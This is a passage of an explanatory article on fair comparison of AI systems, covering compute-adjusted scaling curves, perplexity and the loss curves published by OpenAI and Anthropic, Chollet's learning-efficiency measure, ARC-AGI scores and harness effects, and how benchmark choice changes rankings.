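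A success would still be strong evidence that the system could go well beyond its data. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1912 than is on the web today, and the system may have had too little to learn from. The test is also a poor way to compare two systems, because if both fail, the tester learns nothing about which is better. A fair comparison would require training both systems on the same date-limited corpus and testing them on many later discoveries, including some much easier than general relativity.

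### Curves instead of single scores

Controlled experiments are usually small, and the winner at a small scale may not win at a large one. Researchers therefore train each procedure at several sizes and plot the score against pretraining compute. The usual estimate of compute, in FLOPs, is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training works out how to adjust it. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like those in the BETR experiments, takes about 5.9 × 10²² FLOPs. Half the parameters and twice the tokens would give the same C, although the smaller model would be cheaper to run afterwards.

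In another invented example, models made by learning procedure A score 40 + 10c per cent on a test, and models made by procedure B score 46 + 8c per cent, where c = log₁₀(C / 10²²) and C is training compute in FLOPs. Each tenfold increase in compute raises c by 1. A's developer releases a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs, which scores 70 per cent. B's developer releases one trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, which scores 62 per cent.

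| Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | A's score | B's score | Compute A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 40% | 46% | 3.98 times as much |
| 10²³ | 50% | 54% | 2.51 times |
| 10²⁴ | 60% | 62% | 1.58 times |
| 10²⁵ | 70% | 70% | the same |
| 10²⁶ | 80% | 78% | 0.63 times |

Procedure A's released model scores 8 points higher than procedure B's, but at 10²⁴ FLOPs B is ahead by 2 points. They tie at 10²⁵ FLOPs, and A leads beyond that. Which procedure is better therefore depends on the amount of compute.

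How much of the 8-point gap is due to compute and how much to the procedure depends on whether we use A's curve or B's. On A's curve, the extra compute adds 10 points, so the procedure accounts for −2. On B's curve, the compute adds 8 points and the procedure adds nothing. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the curves have different slopes.

Real curves are less tidy than these. On a test with 1,000 questions, a gap of 2 points between scores of about 60% has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points if the errors are independent, so the lead at 10²⁴ could be chance. The lines also can't stay straight, since A's would reach 100% at 10²⁸ FLOPs. The researchers also have to tune each procedure equally well at every size. If they use settings that suit A's small models for all of B's models, the results will partly reflect that choice of settings.

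### Efficiency gains depend on scale

The last column of the table gives B's compute-equivalent gain over A, the factor by which A's compute would have to change to match B's score. To find it, set the two scores equal. A needs c_A = 0.6 + 0.8c_B, so

gain = 10^(c_A − c_B) = 10^(0.6 − 0.2c_B)

At 10²⁴ FLOPs, c_B is 2 and the gain is 10^0.2, or about 1.58. This measure converts a difference in score into a difference in compute, which is often easier to interpret because two points near the top of a test may take far more compute than two points in the middle.

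The gain in this example shrinks as compute grows, but a gain can also grow with compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up case about mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tested it only on small models might reasonably decide it wasn't worth the effort.

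Real measurements mostly come from small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of open training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model, about a millionth of what a large commercial run might take. At that scale, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, since adding their effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

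Some of the 12-fold gain may come from training on the test task. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Developers of recent training datasets use classifiers to pick text that improves performance, and that text may resemble common benchmarks. BETR selected text for this resemblance on purpose.

It is also unclear whether the gain would grow or shrink in larger models. Patel and Han suspect that it would shrink, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text while large ones can absorb almost anything. The 2019 collection is also small, at about 9 billion tokens. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, so the collection was big enough for these experiments. A run of 10²² FLOPs would need about 180 billion and would have to go through the same text 20 times. At that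 scale, the newer collections' larger size would start to be an advantage.

### Which compute counts

All of these comparisons need a figure for each model's compute, but 6ND covers only pretraining, and developers increasingly spend compute elsewhere. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, estimates that reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. If the two are equal, counting only pretraining misses half of the total.

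Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, can hide even more of the compute behind a system. Suppose a large model uses 500 billion parameters per token and writes a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this requires 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on that text takes 6 × 10²² FLOPs, about a seventeenth as much. A chart of pretraining compute would make the small model look remarkably efficient. The same problem arises in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers, as the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models did. Their developer had already used compute to train the stronger model.

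Whether to count the compute used to train a reused base model depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a company uses 10²⁵ FLOPs to train a base model and builds five products from it, each product depends on all of that compute, but the fifth costs little extra to make. Researchers should count the base model in full when studying how much compute an ability takes, but leave it out when estimating the cost of making one more product.

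Outsiders also often misjudge how much compute a model took to train. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, McCandlish said that people often overestimate the figure. Kaplan said that better algorithms had come to matter more than the size of a single run, but that compute might still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A low figure for the final run therefore doesn't mean that developing the model took little compute. A regression of scores on pretraining compute, like the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues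 used, works best for older open models, whose developers used most of their compute for pretraining and published the amount.

### Compute spent on answering

Systems also use compute when they answer. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and some products make several attempts and choose between them. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as using more test-time compute than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which makes its answers slower but more likely to be correct.

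When a system can run at several cost settings, testers can plot its score at each setting against the cost per question. One system is clearly better than another if it scores higher at every cost. If their curves cross, a cheap system may be the better choice for simple routine work and an expensive one for hard problems. A leaderboard that lists only each system's score at its most expensive setting doesn't show how the systems compare at lower costs.

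A tester who gives both systems the same inference budget has to choose whether to measure it in tokens, FLOPs, price or waiting time. A model that uses 10 billion parameters per token and writes 20,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, ignoring the extra compute needed for long texts. So does a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 2,000 tokens. A limit of 20,000 tokens each would therefore give the larger model ten times the compute. Prices are closer to what a customer cares about, but they include the company's profit margin and change from month to month. Waiting time depends on the hardware and how many other people are using it.

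Testers should also count how many attempts each system makes at a task. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. Extra attempts help when a system writes a program that comes with tests, because it can run the tests and keep the version that passes. They may help little with a medical diagnosis, since nobody knows which of the ten answers is right.

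The budget a benchmark allows can change how fast AI seems to be improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark where a single straight line fitted the trend best. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests these limits may explain the difference, because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Developers began to use more test-time compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the trends alone can't separate their effects.

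A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes a way to check how much of the progress comes from spending more per task. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. If the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon, newer models cost more to run for each hour of human work they replace.

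### Predicting unseen text

Measuring perplexity seems to avoid most of this bookkeeping, because a tester needs only some new text and the probabilities each model assigns to it. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked base models by perplexity, the ranking was close to the benchmark rankings after the models were tuned.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average loss per token, where each token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its average loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.53. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here about 4.6, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between.

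Models divide text into tokens differently, and that spoils a direct comparison. A model whose tokens are longer has more text to get right at each step. Suppose model X divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, while model Y divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. X looks better. But X's total loss is 500 and Y's is 480, so Y predicted the passage better. The remedy is to divide the total by the number of bytes, which is the same for both:

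bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

X scores 0.72 and Y scores 0.69. These scores also measure compression, since a program could use Y's probabilities to store the 1,000 bytes in about 87 bytes.

The choice of text is harder to settle. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well and poetry badly, and a tester who uses a mixture of texts still has to choose the proportions. Models with the same loss on general text can also have different losses on test questions, as the loss-to-loss curves showed. Freshly written text is less likely to be in anyone's training data, but it favours the model with the more recent training cutoff. Thomas and colleagues found that prediction gets worse as the gap in years between the training data and the test text grows. A tester could reduce that advantage by using several kinds of text from several dates and reporting each result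 separately.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. A more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 95%. The second is right 75% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 75%. The first model is more accurate but has the higher loss (0.64 against 0.56), because being so confident when it is wrong adds a lot to its loss.

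The measure also requires a base model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's probabilities to suit conversation or problem-solving, so a released system may predict ordinary text worse than the base model it came from. Companies rarely give outsiders access to their base models, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

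Two companies published their figures at the end of 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of text, and that other methods mainly put the predictor's abilities to use.

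OpenAI measured its base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

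The steeper line covers only about nine months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several doubts about the series. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out code to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for it. That could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o but wouldn't explain a sudden fall two years later. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well.

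Even if the acceleration is real, OpenAI's learning procedure may not have suddenly improved. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and compute within a few months. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss almost three years apart. Cotra and Denain plot the loss against dates, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOPs, which would help to distinguish the effect of a better procedure from that of a larger training run.

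Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. The first, which matters most for comparisons, is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table, based on figures reported by 机器之心, lists each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

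| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Some of o3's lead comes from the test-time compute it spends on reasoning, which base-model loss doesn't measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a floor on a model's capabilities but no ceiling.

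The losses for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (0.237) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) can't be compared because each company used its own text and units. The capability index puts both models on one scale, with Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and Astra at 176.4. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configurations available to the public, so some of Fable 5.2's 3-point lead may come from the test conditions.

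Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse to stay under a limit. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, then make up for it in later training. They would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. If models were ranked by loss, developers would instead be tempted to lower it, which they could do by pretraining on more text like the test text. The third objection, that a limit on loss would push companies towards heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning, applies to regulation and matters little for the use of perplexity as a measure.

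In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much improvement in capability perplexity misses. Among reasoning models with public weights, the capability index at a given base-model perplexity rose over time at 52% of the rate of the best models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. Two models with equal perplexity but released a year apart may therefore differ considerably in capability. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also holds for the leading closed models.

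### When compute should be left out

Adjusting for training compute is a mistake when the question is what a released system can do. For example, a hospital that can use either of the two invented models as shipped should prefer A's 70% to B's 62%. But the hospital also pays for every answer, so the comparison should include the cost of running each system.

To find out whether a system could help with a cyberattack, evaluators should measure how its score changes as the test-time budget grows, rather than limit it to the same budget as a cheaper system. An attacker would spend as much as the attack was worth.

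Even comparing learning procedures at equal compute can mislead if one procedure's main advantage is that it can use more compute. Patel and Han argue that this was the main benefit of the model improvements since 2019. Many stopped large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking impossibly long. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOPs shows almost no benefit from these improvements, because the older designs also train without trouble at that scale.

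## Can we test how efficiently a system learns something new?

When evaluators can't equalise what two systems trained on, they can give both a task new to them and measure how much experience each needs to learn it. In the invented comparison, A needed 20 examples and B needed 60, but A had trained far more beforehand. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a fair measure has to account for that head start, because developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may owe its skill to its programmers or to millions of practice games.

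### The definition and its parts

François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition takes into account the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience of each task, and how far the task goes beyond that experience.

The formal version uses algorithmic complexity. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | K) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult K for free. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, K the system before it starts on the task, and T the shortest program that gets every training example right. Slightly simplified, the three parts are:

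- Priors: P = (H(S) − H(S | K)) / H(S)
- Experience: E = (relevant new information, added up over all training steps) / H(S)
- Generalisation difficulty: G = H(S | T, K) / H(S)

For one task,

efficiency = skill × G / (P + E)

Chollet averages this over tasks, giving more weight to those that matter more. P is the share of the solution that the system already had, so knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly counts. G is the share that neither the starting system nor the simplest rule that fits the examples provides. Chollet illustrates G with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule, "true if above zero", mislabels the test point −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

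Suppose systems A and B learn a new task whose shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long. A's earlier training leaves 200 bits to find, and its 20 examples supply 100 of them, so P = 0.8, E = 0.1 and (in this simple case) G = 0.1. B's earlier training leaves 700 bits to find, and its 60 examples supply 300 of them, so P = 0.3, E = 0.3 and G = 0.4. If both reach the same skill, A's efficiency is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11 times that skill, and B's is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67 times that skill. B is therefore about six times as efficient, even though it needed three times as many examples.

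In practice nobody can calculate these figures. No program can compute H for every string, and compression software gives only an upper limit. For a large language model, K would include billions of parameters. Testers can measure skill and count examples or actions, but those counts are only a rough guide to E. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, at the same level of skill. The definition is therefore useful mainly as advice on how to design a test.

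Not everyone accepts learning efficiency as a definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it grants that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one either. Learning efficiency only has to be worth measuring for us to use it to compare how systems generalise.

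### A puzzle with three examples

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1 (unrelated to ARC, the school-science benchmark). Each task has an average of 3.3 example pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then receives a new first grid and has to draw the second one exactly.

In one of Chollet's tasks, the rule is to keep the shape that appears most often. Suppose the first example has three red crosses and one smaller blue square, and the answer is a single red cross. From this example alone, the rule could be to keep red things, crosses, the larger shape or the more common shape. The second example has four blue squares and two smaller red crosses, and its answer is a blue square, which rules out red things and crosses. The third has one big green rectangle and three single yellow cells,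 and its answer is a yellow cell, which rules out the larger shape. A person can now solve the test grid without being told the rule. The details of these examples are invented.

The tasks are designed to hold P and E steady. They rely only on "core knowledge", which developmental psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. This includes knowing that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as understanding small numbers and basic geometry. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and every test-taker gets the same few examples. Of the original 1,000 tasks, 400 were for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 for private evaluation.

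Chollet also listed the dataset's weaknesses. It didn't measure generalisation difficulty, nobody had shown that its scores predicted anything outside the test, and different tasks might share concepts. The evidence about people was thin, since it came from three people with high IQs, though each task had been solved by at least one of them.

### From puzzles to games

In a 2020 competition, the best program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The top score rose to 53.5% in the 2024 competition, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 also made rapid progress that year. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, released a harder version called ARC-AGI-2. People take about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 on the original, and the foundation checked the tasks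 on more than 400 people. The best competition entry that year scored 24% and cost $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. According to the foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get a grid of 64 by 64 cells, up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a cell selector, but no instructions. They have to find out what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In later levels, they have to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones.

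Designers also had to keep the games different from one another, so they checked whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check is a rough, computable stand-in for Chollet's H(S | K), but it compares games with each other, not with any system's training data.

The score counts actions. If people need h actions on a level and the system takes a, then

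level score = (h / a)²

A system that beats people on a level gets slightly more than full marks for it, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the third and four times as many on the fourth, and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 27%.

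Official runs stop a system once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A system that finished every level within that limit would score at least 4%. At launch the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they must have failed nearly all the levels rather than just finishing them inefficiently.

An earlier preview shows why the scoring rule matters. The 2025 competition ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a system could take up to 96,000 steps in one game. The winner, which scored 12.58%, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those as it could. The games were new to it, but its rank was a poor measure of how efficiently it learned them.

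### Scores at the end of 2026

By November the best models were scoring close to 100% on all three versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. In the 2026 competition, which requires solutions to run offline with limited computing power, the best entries scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

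The 100% score depends on the harness, the software that passes each frame to the model and the chosen action back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, a hidden set ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

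| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't label the harnesses, but its figures for the other models match their adapter scores, so Fable's 97.7% is probably an adapter score too. If so, Astra 6.2 leads Fable by 2 points with adapters but trails it by 11 without them.

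GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter than with the standard harness, and the run cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the September run at $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter, the latter being about $340 for each of the 55 games. More reasoning also lowered the cost. At medium effort in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.6%, and the run cost $48,090 because the model took more actions to solve a game and so had to be called more often.

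Memory seems to matter more than reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The same article warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the official harness of the time.

OpenAI had already complained about that harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The old set-up discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model began each turn with much of its earlier thinking gone. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one set-up without provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. A customer would use a system with its memory switched on, so the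 adapter score is a better measure of the product. The standard score holds the software constant, but it can penalise a model trained to rely on stored reasoning.

### Practising for an unfamiliar task

Chollet wrote in 2019 that an ideal test should be impossible to practise for, and that its designers should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will. Developers have since found ways to generate new grid puzzles and practise on them. They can have a model write and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The winners of the 2025 competition trained on synthetic puzzles.

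ARC Prize believes that frontier models have covered the first two versions densely in this way, whether or not their developers meant to. Some of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the tasks as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet Gemini's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Gemini had evidently been trained on material about the benchmark. This shows that it was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

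In the results table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different ones on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Inkling may have had more training on grid puzzles, or it may be worse at long games, and the two may have been run with different harnesses. Whatever the reason, a good score on one kind of unfamiliar task did not predict the score on the other.

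ARC Prize tried to design the games so that practice would help less. The public set is now a small demonstration, and the hidden games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also aims to exclude systems that developers prepared specially for the benchmark.

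Early tests of specialised harnesses supported this caution. Researchers built harnesses while looking at three public games, then ran them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. A harness can therefore contain much of the solution to a particular game, which Chollet's formula would count as priors.

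As with other hidden tests, though, a company could practise on similar material, in this case thousands of generated puzzle games, and ARC Prize would rely on the company to disclose it. The best official score rose from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September. Better general learning, better memory and training on games could all have contributed, but we can't tell from the scores how much each did.

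In his 2019 paper, Chollet says that a test built on core knowledge is unsuitable for AI systems with more extensive priors. A model trained on much of the web, including discussions of ARC-AGI, clearly has such priors, so by his original rules it shouldn't take the test. ARC-AGI-3 usefully measures how efficiently such a model acts in a new game, but it leaves the model's priors (P) out of the calculation.

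### Tiny networks and the choice of public tasks

The main advance in 2024 was test-time training. For each hidden task, the solver makes many variants of the examples, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and adjusts the model's parameters on them before answering. This fits Chollet's framework, since the examples are the experience that the task allows. But the result also depends on the starting model, and competition rules limit computing only during the test, not while that model is being trained.

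The effect is easy to see in tiny recursive models because their training data is small and public. These networks have 7 million parameters and refine an answer by passing it repeatedly through the same layers. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) trained three of them on different selections of public tasks, then adapted each to the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 2025 competition.

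| Public tasks used beforehand | Passes through the data | Score on hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, the original mixture | 100,000 | 6.67% |
| 1,320 tasks, including answers to more evaluation tasks | 200,000 | 4.25% |
| 230 tasks, chosen to match the hidden set's difficulty | 1,000,000 | 1.27% |

The design was the same each time, yet the best score was about five times the worst. The selection that McGovern expected to be closest to the hidden tasks did worst. Training length changed along with the data, so we can't tell from the experiment which caused the difference. The scores also amount to only about eight, five, and one or two of the 120 hidden tasks solved, so the gap between the top two could easily be chance.

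Even so, the hidden test measures different things for the first and last networks. It measures how well a model is prepared to adapt by training on a broad set of mostly easier puzzles in the first case, and on a narrow set of hard ones in the last. A single score for "tiny recursive models" would hide that difference.

The choice of public tasks for training can also make the developer's own tests unreliable. In the two larger experiments, McGovern trained on nearly all of the public evaluation tasks and left ten for testing, too few to detect a success rate of a few per cent. In another experiment, McGovern started from a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 and tested it on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Six of those tasks were also in ARC-AGI-1, and solving them alone would give a score of 5%, about as high as the scores under study.

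Small systems can also use priors in place of experience. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on the public puzzles alone. Its experience is unusually easy to count, but Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training ones, so the evaluation mostly tests whether the network can combine familiar concepts in new ways. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It searches for a short rule that explains the examples, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. It needs hardly any training data because Case and Danger wrote so much of the relevant knowledge into it, and nobody has a way to convert that knowledge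 into an equivalent number of training examples.

### People's experience comes in other units

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The human data for this comparison come from ARC-AGI-3 tests in which 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at candidate games. Participants were new to each game and received no instructions. Ten people tried each game, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

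The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which is stricter than a typical person's performance because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. But testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using few actions, so some may have explored more than they needed to.

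Efficiency can be measured in several units, and counting actions favours computers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score doesn't count internal computation. A model can write pages of reasoning, or simulate the game in code, before each move. If the unit were money, people would win easily. A tester's fee of $115 to $140 covered about nine games, so a solved game cost about $18 to $21 with the bonus, compared with about $340 for GPT-6 Astra.

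People and models also receive different input. A person sees a coloured picture, while a model typically gets 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, decides how well systems do. ARC Prize disagrees, pointing out that Opus 4.6 could solve a game through the same interface once it had the right harness. That shows the format doesn't always stop a model from solving a game, but it may still make the model use more moves.

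The larger difference between people and AI systems is the experience they have before the first move. An adult has spent decades handling objects and may have played hundreds of video games. ARC Prize leaves out letters, numbers and familiar images such as keys to reduce that advantage, but there is no way to equate a childhood with a trillion tokens of text. BabyLM compares models with children by word count, which omits everything a child sees and touches. A system that matches the human baseline for moves in a new game therefore hasn't necessarily learned from as little experience as people did.

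### New games and new languages

Chollet suggested another design, in which the tester knows more about each system's training history. A developer trains a system on one game, and an independent tester then writes related games with new rules. The score is the amount of play the system needs to reach a set standard on each new game, adjusted for how different that game is from the original. If two developers start from scratch and use only the original game, the tester knows what both systems were trained on, which isn't the case with a web-trained model.

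Researchers outside ARC Prize also can't get its hidden games for general academic use, so *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent that writes programs to model unknown environments, uses the 25 public games. A test by the software company Agno uses them too. In that test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.3 on its own and 96.4 with notes that GPT-5.6 wrote from its own play. The score counted Gemini's actions but not the ones GPT-5.6 had needed to write the notes. Designers of learning tests have to decide whose experience to count, especially when agents share a memory.

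Languages are an attractive alternative because a tester can control every word a system receives. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and example translations for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The models translated worse than a person who had learned from the same materials. In work presented in 2025, Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all of the book's benefit came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. Counting the book's pages would therefore have overstated how much usable experience the models received.

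Once a test like this is public, its language is no longer new, so a tester might invent one for each comparison. An invented language could still resemble real ones, and a system trained on more of the world's languages would guess its grammar more easily. Testing each system before it receives any examples gives a partial check. If system A already translates 40% of the sentences correctly and system B translates 5%, then A started with relevant knowledge, and counting the examples each needs to reach 80% would overstate how efficiently A learns. Equal starting scores are weaker evidence of equal prior knowledge, because knowing how languages usually work may help only after the first few examples.

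## How much does the choice of benchmarks decide the ranking?

The choice of tests can decide which system ranks first, even when every score is accurate and free of contamination. Suppose system X scores 80, 70, 60 and 40 on four tests, and system Y scores 70, 65, 62 and 55. Y leads on average, 63 to 62.5, but without the fourth test X leads, 70 to 65.7. Of the 15 ways to choose one or more of the four tests, X has the higher average in six, Y in eight, and they tie in one.

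### Four tasks out of eight

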